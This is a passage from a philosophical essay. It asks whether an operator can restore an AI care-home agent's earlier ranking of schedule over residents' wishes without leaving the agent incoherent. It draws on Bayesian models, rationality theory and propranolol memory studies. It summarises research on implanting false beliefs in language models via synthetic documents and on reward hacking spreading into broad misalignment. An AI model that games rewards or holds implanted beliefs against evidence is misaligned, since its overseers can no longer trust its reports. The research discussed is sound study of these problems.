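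Option (d) leaves the agent's beliefs alone. The agent is 80% confident that overriding does serious harm, but it overrides anyway because it now gives harm a weight of less than 1.25 units instead of 3. The original agent never gave harm so little weight. If someone had convinced it on release day that *H* had a probability of 0.8, it would have put residents' wishes first. The new weight would also affect other decisions. For a gain of 1 in punctuality, the original agent refused any action with more than a one-in-three chance of serious harm, while the altered agent accepts chances of up to four in five. Raising the value of punctuality from 1 to more than 2.4 would also restore the overriding, but the agent might then cut short a meal or a therapy session to save time.

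In this model, the agent's choice depends on its prior, the likelihood ratio, its values and the evidence. If the first three are as they were at release and the agent has taken in the logs, it puts wishes first. An agent that has taken in the logs and still overrides wishes must therefore differ from the release-day agent in at least one of those three. So restoring the old behavior while keeping the logs can require giving the agent values it never had.

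In the flattery version, by contrast, the operator has to remove only what the flattery added. A family's praise is about as likely whether or not overriding wishes is harmful, so its likelihood ratio for *H* is close to 1 without anyone changing it. The restored agent can keep its original prior, weights and way of reading evidence, reread every message, and go on overriding wishes.

### Models that keep no record of their reasons

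A language model has no list of reasons that an operator could edit, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones its ranking is based on. People are similar. Doyle reports experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after its basis had been destroyed. The philosopher Gilbert Harman took this as evidence that people don't track justifications, and Gärdenfors added that the burden of tracking them outweighs the benefit. Doyle replied that a computer system may be useful without resembling human psychology. His reply supports building a truth maintenance system, but it doesn't help the operator of an agent that lacks one.

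Researchers have nevertheless tested whether changing one belief in a model changes related beliefs as it should. In an early study, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about a hypothetical world in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person had studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate exactly what a rational agent should believe after learning something new. They then edited the language model by fine-tuning and compared the two models on 5,000 test cases.

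The edits worked on the sentences they targeted. When an edit should also have changed the answer about a dependent fact, the language model's answers matched the Bayesian standard for 97% of those dependent facts before the edit and 1% afterwards. One edit changed a woman's university, which in this world made her most likely a politician instead of a Hollywood producer, but the edited model's answers didn't reflect that. Answers about other people hardly changed.

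If an edit to a value behaved the same way, the care-home agent would state that the schedule comes first while its other attitudes continued to favour the residents' wishes. The wet-floor rule would survive, but so would the bridge principle. The result comes from one editing method and a very small model, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. But some of their 12 open problems don't depend on model size. What a model should conclude from new information depends on its background beliefs, which editors seldom check. It's also not obvious that training on fixed text teaches a model how to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of similar training may not make it revise them rationally.

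### Later attempts to change what models believe

Later methods have wider effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and tested whether it used them in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Editing particular facts inside the network often implanted only part of a claim. Carefully written prompts got the model to use a claim, but it tended to abandon the claim under pressure. Fine-tuning on about 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, worked much better. A model taught this way that cakes bake at 450°F applied the figure in other tasks, and models trained this way usually held on to their claims in debate.

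The exceptions were claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If an operator tried option (b) with documents saying that moving visits is harmless, the agent might similarly schedule as though *H* were improbable but still recognise the harm when asked to review the logs. Slocum and colleagues tested only facts and note that the results may differ for values.

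A line in AGENTS.md is a prompt, which is the easiest of these tools to use but one of the shallower ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model hold prompted beliefs more deeply. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, pairing each document with its fact in a marked part of the prompt. For facts outside the training set, the share of answers to simple questions that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 0.09 to 0.86. But when a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited contrary authorities, it still abandoned these beliefs more often than individually trained ones. A restored line in AGENTS.md would face much the same pressure every time the agent read the care-home logs.

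*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes close to testing the removal of a bridge. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring can become misaligned much more broadly, apparently because they associate such cheating with bad conduct in general. To break that association, Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented the cheating as acceptable. The models then described cheating favourably, but still became broadly misaligned when later training taught them to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably add new associations, but do not reliably override existing ones and have unpredictable effects when used for that purpose. Selective reversion in the injury version must override an existing association, because the agent already connects injuries with a reason to change its conduct.

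Attempts to override a belief can also do damage elsewhere. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites work in which training on synthetic documents harmed models' capabilities and made their preferences less coherent. Sutradhar and Roger found no loss on three standard tests of ability, but models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. None of these harms follows logically from the implanted claim. Removing a bridge from a language model may therefore affect more than the conclusions that depended on it, and an operator could not predict those other effects by tracing arguments.

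One line of work does fit the Bayesian example closely. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, influenced models' answers in two ways at once. They put up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, such as a narcissist's, into the prompt. They also "steered" the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, making the persona more or less likely whatever the prompt contained. If *o* is the odds that the model answers as the persona would, their formula is

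log *o* = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γ* · *N*^(1−*α*)

Here *m* is the strength of the steering, *b* reflects the model's initial leaning, *N* is the number of examples, and *a*, *γ* and *α* are constants fitted to the data. Steering acts like a change of prior, the examples act like evidence, and the two add together. Across five sets of questions, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used in the fitting.

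The care-home numbers add up in the same way. In base-2 logarithms, the original prior odds are −2 and the evidence in the logs adds 4. The agent stops overriding once the total reaches −1. Option (b) lowers the prior odds to −6, so the total is −2 and the agent overrides again. The match with Bigelow and colleagues' work is limited, because their evidence was sample answers to imitate, not reports of harm to weigh. Steering also stopped working predictably when it was too strong, and it had no clear effect on some models. But within the range where the formula holds, a model steered against a persona needs more examples to adopt it and still takes those examples into account.

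Most operators would fine-tune the agent until it overrode wishes again, without choosing among the four options. The training could change its prior, its reading of the evidence, its concern for residents or some mixture of these, and the restored schedules would look the same in each case. To find out which had changed, the operator could ask copies of the agent how likely overriding is to cause serious harm, show them more cases to see whether the answer changes, and then offer them trade-offs between punctuality and injuries unrelated to anyone's wishes. A copy that rates the harm as likely and also accepts the other injuries has probably lost some of the concern for residents it had at release.

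## Is it irrational to hold values that one's own memories speak against?

Suppose the operator restores the old line in AGENTS.md and changes nothing else. In the injury version, the agent then puts the schedule first, while its logs hold 40 cases of distress or injury that followed from doing so. Someone who thinks this agent irrational could argue as follows:

1. The agent has the evidence of the 40 cases.
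2. By the agent's own standards, that evidence supports putting residents' wishes first.
3. The agent puts the schedule first.
4. Rationality forbids that combination.

If all four premises are true, the agent is irrational. But some ways of reverting an agent make one or another of them false.

### Does the agent have the evidence?

Storing a file on a disk doesn't yet give the agent the evidence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes the philosopher John Broome's case of Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her and doesn't know it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois isn't irrational if she eats it. Some philosophers conclude that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available.

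The care-home agent loads AGENTS.md in every session but may open the old daily logs only when it searches for something. If it never opens them in a session, its position is much like Lois's, except that it could have looked. The charge of irrationality is strongest against an agent that has just read the cases. An operator could avoid the charge by excluding the logs from the agent's sessions, but then there would be little point in keeping them.

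The form of the memories also matters. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls beliefs and intentions "judgment-sensitive" because, unlike perceptions, they respond to reasoning. On a common view, only judgment-sensitive attitudes can be incoherent with one another, so a person whose beliefs don't match what she sees has made a mistake other than incoherence. A raw record of a fall is closer to a perception than to an opinion, but a stored verdict is an opinion and can directly conflict with the restored ranking. If the operator deletes the verdicts and keeps only the raw records, the old ranking may not conflict with anything until the agent draws a conclusion from the records.

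### Whose standards, and whose ranking?

In the flattery version, the second premise is false. By the standards the agent had at release, a family's praise and accusations are weak evidence of what is good for residents, so the operator can restore the old ranking without making the agent irrational.

In the injury version, the premise is true unless the operator substantially changed the agent's concern for safety or its way of reading evidence. After such a change, anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong must appeal to other standards, such as those the agent had at release.

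The third premise also needs qualifying, because the agent might follow the restored line without sharing it. A nurse who thinks a protocol is mistaken can coherently think she ought to follow it until the home changes it. The agent could likewise believe that overriding wishes harms residents and that it should still carry out the operator's instructions. The charge applies to an agent that holds the old ranking as its own value and sides with the schedule even where no instruction covers the case.

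### Two kinds of irrationality

Worsnip points out in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* that we evaluate beliefs in at least two ways: by whether the evidence supports them and by how well they cohere with one another. Philosophers call these substantive and structural rationality, and apply both to intentions too. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational, because she has strong reasons not to. Someone who intends to go to medical school and believes she must take the entrance exam, but doesn't intend to take it, is structurally irrational, whether or not medical school would suit her.

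The fourth premise can therefore be read as a structural rule or a substantive one. The structural rule forbids the agent to judge that it ought to put wishes first while intending to put the schedule first. Under the substantive rule, the agent must not disregard its strong evidence, whatever it thinks of that evidence. An agent can break the substantive rule without breaking the structural one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baseball fan who overestimates how strong her evidence is and so believes that the Orioles will win today, though her attitudes don't conflict with each other.

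Even the structural rule leaves open which attitude should go. Let *J* mean that the agent judges that it ought to grant a wish, *I* that it intends to grant it, and R "rationality requires that". The rule could then take either of two forms:

Narrow scope: *J* → R(*I*)

Wide scope: R(*J* → *I*)

The two rules differ in the case of Ava, an environmental activist who comes to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Under the narrow-scope rule, rationality requires her to intend to do it. Under the wide-scope rule, she can also comply by dropping the belief. Fogal and Risberg report in *Coherence and Incoherence* that the narrow-scope view has largely fallen out of favour. If the wide-scope view is right, a clash in the reverted agent shows only that it should give up either the old ranking or its judgement against that ranking, not that it should return to the new ranking.

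Some inconsistency may also be harmless. An author can believe every claim in her book and still believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere. These beliefs can't all be true, but arguably she isn't irrational. An agent with hundreds of stored lessons could reasonably think the same about them. But that wouldn't excuse the reverted agent, because it can identify which lesson conflicts with its ranking.

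### Acting against a judgement, or losing it

Suppose the operator's edit changes what the agent pursues but leaves its judgement that overriding people's wishes is wrong. The agent then acts against its own judgement, which is called weakness of will or akrasia. Most philosophers treat this as a clear case of structural irrationality, although Nomy Arpaly has argued that acting against one's best judgement can be rational. Her view seems right for some reverted agents. If an agent formed the judgement because it was flattered, and still holds it after the edit, it does better to act against it.

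If the edit also removes the judgement, the agent becomes oblivious. It reads 40 reports of harm and sees nothing in them that bears on its ranking, much as the baseball fan misjudges her evidence. In an intermediate case, an agent might concede that the logs strongly support the claim that overriding harms residents, yet not believe the claim. The clash is then between two of its beliefs rather than between a belief and an intention.

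When the evidence is good, the oblivious agent seems worse. The weak-willed agent still has a correct belief about what happens to residents, so it can warn a new nurse or tell the operator that the ranking is a mistake. Its fault is also easier to detect, because someone who knows nothing about caring for frail people can compare what the agent says about overriding wishes with how it schedules visits. Finding the oblivious agent's fault requires reading the logs and deciding what they show. An operator may still prefer the oblivious agent because it won't object to the ranking.

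When the evidence is poor, however, it is better for the agent to lose both the new ranking and the judgement behind it than to lose the ranking alone. In the flattery version, an agent that loses both has lost only a mistake. If it keeps the judgement, it still holds a belief it has no good reason to hold, and it acts against that belief every morning.

### Harman on giving up what one can get back

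Gilbert Harman contrasts two theories of when a person may keep a belief in *Change in View* (1986), which Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book. A foundations theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to give up beliefs for which they lack an adequate one. A coherence theory lets people keep a belief unless they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Harman prefers the coherence theory because people seldom keep track of their justifications.

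In the injury version, the restored ranking also fails the coherence theory's test, when that theory is applied to values. Under the theory, an attitude's origin doesn't matter, so it doesn't count against the ranking that the agent holds it because the operator restored it. But the 40 cases give the agent a positive reason to reject the belief behind the ranking, that a punctual round keeps residents safe.

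*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) similarly argues that, even by the coherence theory's rules, it is irrational for people to keep a belief after experimenters have told them that its original basis was unsound. Doyle shows that a reason-tracking program could imitate Harman's conservatism by giving each belief a reason that holds until something directly challenges the belief. The 40 injuries and upsets directly challenge the restored ranking, but nothing in the flattery logs challenges it.

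Harman also proposes rules for changing one's mind. One of them, the Get Back Principle, says that people should not give up a belief that they could immediately and rationally reinstate. Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, phrase it as advice to "avoid giving up things that you can infer right back". Another rule is to change as little as possible, counting the explicit beliefs one adds and drops. By that count alone, the smallest change that removes the new ranking is to drop it and keep the bridge principle that led to it. The Get Back Principle forbids this, because the agent could immediately infer the new ranking again. An operator who restores only one line of AGENTS.md has made this kind of change.

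The agent hasn't broken the rule, because the operator made the change, but it is now in a state it couldn't have reached by following the rule. What it should do next depends partly on another of Harman's rules, which tells people not to take on new beliefs about questions that don't interest them. Until someone asks for something that would delay the round, the agent has no need to work out whether wishes come first. Once someone does, it needs an answer, and it has everything required to work one out.

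### Feldman's criticisms

Feldman finds Harman's principles hard to assess because Harman never makes clear what goal they serve. People sometimes change their views for practical reasons, as when a politician adopts the opinion of the electorate, and Feldman can't tell whether such reasons are relevant to Harman's project. If the Get Back Principle is meant only to save effort, the operator can reply that medicines arriving on time are worth a few wasted inferences. That reply is irrelevant if the principle is meant to keep beliefs in line with evidence. The evidential reading seems to capture what is wrong in the injury version, because the agent had good grounds for the ranking it lost, and losing it would be a problem even if rederiving it took no effort.

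Feldman also objects that Harman's two theories leave out the obvious possibility that people can replace a justification they have lost. Feldman no longer knew what had first justified his belief that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. By contrast, if he believed that it would be sunny for Sunday's picnic, with no forecast and no comparable reason to trust himself, the belief would be unjustified even if nothing counted against it.

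The restored ranking is like the picnic belief if the agent has only a line in a file to support it. It would be more like the belief about Cuomo if the agent knew that the operator's rules had usually worked out well, though the agent would still have 40 cases against this particular rule.

Another of Feldman's points is relevant to how much an edit removes. Suppose *P* obviously implies *Q* and *Q* obviously implies *R*, but *P* doesn't obviously imply *R*. Harman argued that if people must believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs, then anyone who believes *P* must believe *R*. Feldman replies that they must believe *R* only once they actually believe *Q*. The agent may likewise have gone from the logs to its ranking through a middle step, such as "moving visits causes falls". If the operator deletes only the ranking, the agent is one obvious step away from it. If the operator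 deletes the middle step too, the agent's obvious failure is that it doesn't believe moving visits causes falls, and lacking the deleted ranking is no longer an obvious failure.

Harman's preference for the coherence theory also relies on human limitations. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticises Harman's inference that if one of two methods of revising beliefs is too hard, the other must be the rational one. That inference seems even weaker for an agent that can store 40 dated reports and search them in a second.

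### Can experience require a change of values?

A follower of Hume would say that no experience rationally requires anyone to hold a fundamental value, because all of an agent's reasons depend on its desires or ends. On this view, forty injuries give an agent a reason only if it cares about residents' safety.

This reply doesn't help much in the injury version, where the new ranking is a derived value and the agent's own concern for safety gives it a reason to grant the wish. One argument for the desire-based view starts from the premise that it is irrational not to take what one believes to be the means to one's ends. The reply does work for an agent whose concern about harm the operator has reduced, since on the Humean view that agent has made no mistake, but this defence depends on the operator having made the agent care less about injuries.

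Restoring a ranking also doesn't automatically give the agent a reason to act on it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagined Jo, who intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If Jo doesn't intend to use a cleaver, her attitudes are inconsistent. But Darwall denied that this inconsistency gives her a reason to use one, since otherwise people could create reasons for atrocities just by adopting goals that require them. In the same way, the operator can't justify moving a frail resident's visit by pointing out that the agent now ranks punctuality first.

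Michael Smith holds that desires are subject to standards of coherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his account, a person has a reason to do something if she would be motivated to do it after correcting the incoherence in her attitudes. Suppose the reverted agent still starts the round late when floors are wet and still gives slow eaters extra time. Its attitudes would probably be more coherent if it also cared about falls that happen after visits are moved, so on Smith's account it may have a reason to put wishes first even though it currently has no inclination to. The main difficulty is that an incoherence can usually be removed in more than one way. The agent could instead stop caring about wet floors and slow eaters, and Smith would need to explain why that correction is the wrong one.

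### Could the evidence permit both rankings?

Another defence of the reverted agent is that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one evaluation. Two careful managers might read the 40 cases and disagree, without either being irrational, about how many late medicines are worth accepting to prevent one fall. If so, the old ranking might be as reasonable as the new one.

That alone wouldn't justify the operator in changing the agent's mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* discusses a principle that permits someone to keep a hypothesis after learning of a rival that the evidence supports equally well. If the principle also holds for values, the agent was entitled to keep the new ranking, because it held that ranking when the operator stepped in. The article also raises the objection that finding equally good rivals should make a person less confident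 in her own view. An agent that recognised both rankings as reasonable should probably hold either one with some hesitation.

The evidence also probably doesn't permit such a large difference of opinion. One example of a permissible difference in the literature is between credences, or degrees of belief, of 0.6 and 0.61. In the previous section's worked example, the agent's probability of serious harm would have to fall from 0.8 to below 1/3 before overriding made sense. A difference of opinion about how much harm matters is easier to accept, but the agent would still have to give harm less than half its original weight.

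Attitudes that are permissible separately can be irrational together. If the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 that something is true, it also permits a credence of either 0.4 or 0.39 that it is false. But it is irrational to combine 0.61 with 0.4, because they add up to more than 1. An operator who restores only the ranking risks giving the AI a similar mixture, with beliefs from one reasonable view and priorities from another. An agent that thinks serious harm likely, cares about it as much as it did at release and still overrides wishes holds neither manager's view.

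### Does coherence matter?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls requirements that demand only formal coherence a myth. People normally believe something because they think the evidence supports it, not because it fits with their other beliefs, and pursuing the fit for its own sake seems fetishistic. If Kolodny is right, the operator should ask whether each of the agent's attitudes is correct, not whether they clash. Selective reversion is still open to objection in the injury version, because the agent fails to respond to 40 cases that give it a reason to change.

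Treating coherence as a goal has a consequence that supports Kolodny's doubts. If the operator locks the old ranking so that the weak-willed agent can't change it, the agent can become coherent only by ceasing to believe that overriding wishes is wrong. If the agent has a reason to be coherent, and a reason to take whatever means are necessary for that, it has a reason to disbelieve 40 accurate reports. Some philosophers deny that a reason to pursue an end gives someone a reason to take the necessary means. Michael Bratman, who bases the reason to be coherent on self-governance, replies instead that this reason no longer applies when someone can't change the attitudes in question. On either reply, an operator shouldn't regard the agent as improved merely because it has stopped disagreeing with its restored ranking.

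A more modest reason to want a coherent agent is that, as some philosophers suggest, coherence makes people interpretable by others. Critics object that it may not always do so, and that people may not always have a reason to be interpretable. This objection matters if the reason has to apply to everyone in every case, but an operator needs only a reason that usually holds. An agent that says it is wrong to override people's wishes and then overrides them is hard to supervise, because its statements don't predict its actions.

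According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip defends the importance of structural rationality against the recent tendency to treat it as a by-product of responding to reasons. In *What is (In)coherence?* he proposes that attitudes are incoherent if part of holding them is being disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of them all. For example, if someone believes that she must leave now to go shopping and calmly accepts that she isn't going to leave, she arguably doesn't intend to go shopping.

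An operator could test this on a copy of the weak-willed agent by showing it its statement that overriding is wrong alongside a week of its schedules. If the copy changes its view or how it schedules, the two attitudes probably did conflict. If it acknowledges both and shows no tendency to change either, Worsnip's account suggests that it lacks one of the attitudes, and its statements about overriding may not express a real belief. A critic could reply that people sometimes knowingly act against their judgement. The account seems to commit Worsnip to saying that this either never happens or isn't structurally irrational.

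In his earlier work, Scanlon goes further than Worsnip by reserving the word "irrational" for structural failures. By that usage, only the weak-willed agent is irrational, and the oblivious agent is merely wrong about what it has reason to do. The dispute is partly about a word, since Scanlon doesn't deny that people ought to respond to their reasons. But his emphasis on an agent's own judgement limits the Humean and permissive defences. Even if the 40 cases don't require any particular value, an agent that judges that they settle the matter can't coherently carry on as before.

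Removing a conflict between attitudes also doesn't guarantee that they fit together. Fogal and Risberg distinguish coherent attitudes, which support one another, from neutral ones, which neither support nor oppose one another. The beliefs that it is raining and that Washington is the US capital are neutral. If the operator in the injury version removes the bridge principle along with the new ranking, the logs and the old ranking may become neutral. The agent then isn't incoherent, but if the cases have also destroyed its belief that a punctual round keeps residents safe, its ranking has no support. In the flattery version, the agent keeps that belief, which still supports the old ranking.

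### Incoherent and right, coherent and wrong

An agent can be coherent and still be wrong about the residents. Suppose that in the injury version the agent logged falls that happened after it overrode a wish but rarely logged other falls. The home's accident book, which the agent has never seen, shows that falls were just as common on mornings when every resident got the visit she had asked for. An unreverted agent that puts wishes first is coherent and responds sensibly to the evidence it has, but is mistaken about the falls. Titelbaum notes that a person with misleading evidence can rationally believe something false.

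Suppose the operator reverts a copy of this agent, and its judgement survives the edit. The copy believes that overriding wishes injures people but still does it. It is incoherent, but its schedule is the better one if the falls were the only reason to change it. The copy deserves no credit for this, because it would have kept to the same schedule if the logs had been accurate. The operator could discover the clash by asking the copy more questions about its values, but would have to check the accident book to find out whether to correct the judgement or the ranking.

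## What happens to people who keep a memory but lose their response to it?

Psychologists have tried to weaken people's emotional response to frightening memories while leaving their memory of the facts alone. They give people propranolol, a common blood-pressure drug, around the time they recall something frightening. If this works, the patient is in much the same position as the reverted care-home agent, which still has the 40 cases on file but no longer responds to them as it did.

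*Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation* (Elsey and Kindt, 2016) describes the work on rats that the idea comes from. Researchers taught rats to freeze at a tone by following it with an electric shock. Later they played the tone again and blocked the production of new proteins in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. A day later the rats no longer froze. Blocking protein production six hours after the tone did not have this effect. Recall apparently makes a memory unstable for a while, until the brain stabilises it again in a process called reconsolidation. Propranolol may interfere with that process in people.

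### Expecting a shock without fearing it

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, tested 60 people over three days. On the first day, participants saw two pictures of spiders and learned that a shock tended to follow one of them. On the second day, 20 participants took 40 mg of propranolol and then saw the shock picture once, without a shock. Another 20 did the same with a placebo, and the remaining 20 took propranolol but didn't see the picture. On the third day, everyone saw both pictures repeatedly without shocks. They then received a few unannounced shocks, which often revive a fear that has faded, and saw the pictures again.

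The researchers measured fear by how hard participants blinked at a sudden loud noise, since frightened people startle more. They also asked participants how strongly they expected a shock. On the third day, those who had taken propranolol and seen the picture startled no more at the shock picture than at the safe one, even after the reminder shocks. The other two groups still startled more at the shock picture, and this difference came back after the reminder shocks. Propranolol didn't change how strongly participants expected a shock. Yong (2009) quotes Kindt in *More on propranolol*: "There was no memory erasure, just elimination of the fearful response." The experiment couldn't show whether the fear itself had been erased or had only become unavailable.

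### Attempts to repeat the result

Kindt's laboratory repeated the result several times. *High Trait Anxiety* (2013) pooled six of its studies and found that the startle response fell by a similar amount in each. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* (2020), a study of 127 volunteers, reported that the effect lasted at least two weeks. When participants were reminded with one picture, only their fear of that picture weakened, but when they were reminded with the shock itself, they lost their fear of every picture that had come with it.

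Other attempts to reproduce the effect failed. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, gave propranolol to 44 people and found no reduction in fear. *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* (2016) also failed to reproduce it. In Leuven, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) ran a double-blind study with 60 people, reported in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*. Fear of the picture paired with shocks persisted in every group, and reminder shocks revived it equally easily in all of them. One group took propranolol again before the final test and startled less at everything, but only while the drug was active.

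Kindt's own laboratory then tested 91 people in an attempt to replicate one of its earlier successes. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) found no sign that propranolol had disrupted the fear memory, and reminder shocks brought the fear back in all groups.

The failures are hard to interpret. Stemerding's participants began the third day startling about as much at the safe picture as at the shock picture, which left no clear difference for the drug to remove. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017), another failure from Kindt's laboratory, reports that its participants had learned the fear only weakly. Researchers often suggest that the reminder failed to make the memory unstable. That may be right, but as Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge, the only way to tell in people whether a memory became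 unstable is by whether the whole procedure worked, so this explanation could fit almost any failure. It seems that people can sometimes lose a fear response while still remembering the facts, but researchers can't produce this result reliably.

### Phobias and trauma

Results in people with long-standing fears are more relevant here because they also have beliefs that support the fear. Elsey and Kindt describe a 2015 study of 45 people who were very afraid of spiders. Almost all of those who faced a tarantula and then took propranolol could touch it four days later, while almost nobody in the two comparison groups could. A year later, the treated participants could still touch a smaller tarantula. But their phobic beliefs were unchanged at first after treatment, and took several months to match their behaviour.

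For those months, the participants acted against their beliefs, much like the weak-willed agent of the previous section. Their beliefs eventually changed, probably because they were wrong and each harmless encounter with a spider was evidence against them. An operator who restores the old ranking in the injury version shouldn't expect the agent's beliefs to change in the same way, because the next moved visit may end in another fall.

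A later study suggests that the encounters mattered a great deal. Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, treated 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia. Propranolol did no better than a placebo in the short term. Over a year it did better, but only for participants who encountered spiders again two days after treatment. Those whose first encounter was in the laboratory after four weeks gained no such advantage. The researchers suggest that people need to find out soon after treatment that they can approach a spider without panic, and that this changes how they see themselves. However, measures such as heart rate fell just as much after the placebo, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the drug had taken physical effect.

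Trials for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have also had mixed results. In *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, 60 adults took propranolol or a placebo and then recalled their trauma, once a week for six weeks. The propranolol group improved more and was still ahead six months later, according to a 2025 systematic review and meta-analysis by Li, Zhang and colleagues. In a similar French trial with 66 adults, the two groups improved equally during treatment, but over the next three months the propranolol group kept improving while the placebo group got worse.

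### What might be lost with the feeling

The philosopher Elisa Hurley argued in 2007 that even if the treatment works perfectly, the patient still loses something. In a passage quoted in *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Memory Suppressor as Cognitive Enhancement"*, Hurley says that the emotions people feel during an event register its "evaluative significance". Someone who no longer has those emotions may remember who attacked her and when, but she has lost touch with the moral injury she suffered. Hurley is also concerned about people who have done violence, such as soldiers, because regret can help them and their communities recover from a war.

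Losing the emotional response to a memory could change how a person acts, as in an example by the philosopher Alexandre Erler, retold in *Memory-Modulation*. Elisabeth and Sonya were both bullied at school. When their former classmates invite them to parties, Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. Elisabeth envies Sonya, so she takes propranolol. She then remembers the bullying without pain or resentment and treats her classmates as if she had forgiven them, though they have never apologized. She seems happier, but if they owed her an apology before she took the drug, they still do, and she is now less likely to ask for it.

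In *The normativity of memory modification* (2008), which Phillips (2008) discusses in *Preventing Bad Memories*, Liao and Sandberg argue that guilt and repugnance are the appropriate reaction to the thought of committing a crime. Someone whose emotional memories have been weakened, they argue, might commit the crime and not regret it. They also ask whether a duty to remember is a duty to remember the feeling or only the facts. A victim who has to identify her attacker may need only the facts. It is less clear that facts are enough for a Holocaust survivor who has a duty to remember for the sake of humankind.

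The same distinction applies in the care home. The agent needs only its logs to tell an inspector how many residents fell after it moved their visits, but when it decides whether to move the next visit, it also has to give those falls some weight.

Liao and Sandberg think individuals considering these drugs should decide for themselves how much the different values matter, provided the choice harms neither them nor anyone else. Tenenbaum and Reese, whom Phillips also cites, see more of a conflict between the patient's interests and society's. They propose that doctors warn patients about social drawbacks, such as becoming a less effective witness in court.

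### When the response is out of proportion

Elsey and Kindt reply to Hurley that an extreme emotional reaction is a poor guide to whether anyone did wrong. A hostage-taker has done wrong even if the hostage isn't traumatised, and an accident can traumatise people when nobody is to blame. People with PTSD often feel guilty about things that others did to them, and weakening their emotional response could make their feelings fit the facts better. Leah Rosenberg, who also defends the treatment, argues that memories that leave people emotionally paralysed can't plausibly be improving their moral judgement.

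Treatment also doesn't seem to remove warranted fear. Elsey and Kindt saw a treated participant react fearfully when a tarantula bared its fangs after clumsy handling.

This reply concerns responses that don't fit the event, so it doesn't refute Hurley, whose argument is strongest for responses that do. The agent's new deference in the flattery version is more like a patient's misplaced guilt, but the response in the injury version is at least partly warranted.

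The agent's response could still be excessive. After 40 cases, it might refuse to move any visit, even when the resident has only a slight preference about the time. Making the agent somewhat more flexible would then be an improvement. But selective reversion restores the ranking it had on release day, before it had seen any injuries, and that ranking could easily fit the facts worse than the excessive response did.

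### Can the feeling be removed on its own?

The ethicist and newborn-care doctor Dominic Wilkinson doubts that the facts survive, as both sides have so far assumed. In *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated* (2025), he argues that memory and emotion are so intertwined that a treatment aimed at the feeling could also alter the memory, and so change who the person is. He accepts that the present treatment doesn't erase memories, but notes that doctors have begun to use it for people whose partners betrayed them, and he wants limits on treating such pain as a medical problem.

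The experiments provide some evidence against Wilkinson's worry, because participants who lost the startle response still expected the shock. Elsey and Kindt add that PTSD patients remembered their trauma well after treatment, even when they had to write an account of it from scratch. However, expecting a shock after a picture requires remembering only one simple fact. Remembering a marriage that ended in betrayal involves selecting and connecting thousands of details, and feelings presumably affect which ones come to mind. Elsey and Kindt themselves suggest that a weaker emotional response might help patients fit a trauma into a coherent life story, which would be welcome but would still change how they remember it.

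An AI agent's operator can at least check that the log files are identical before and after the edit, but the agent may still use them differently. With the old ranking restored, it may search the logs for injuries less often, or summarise a fall as a minor delay to the round.

### How an agent's value differs from a fear

A startle response is a reflex that people don't reason their way into. People with phobias often know that their fear is excessive and want to be rid of it. The agent in the injury version, by contrast, reached its new ranking from evidence and would defend it. The propranolol studies are therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone removes a well-grounded value.

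Elsey and Kindt consider a closer case, in which a regime uses the drug to weaken a recruit's aversion to torture. They doubt this would be easy, because the treatment has so far worked on mostly irrational fears that patients don't identify with. They also note that people can relearn a fear after treatment, so a soldier would probably become afraid again in real combat. But they base these predictions about moral aversions and battlefield fear on experiments involving spiders and mild shocks.

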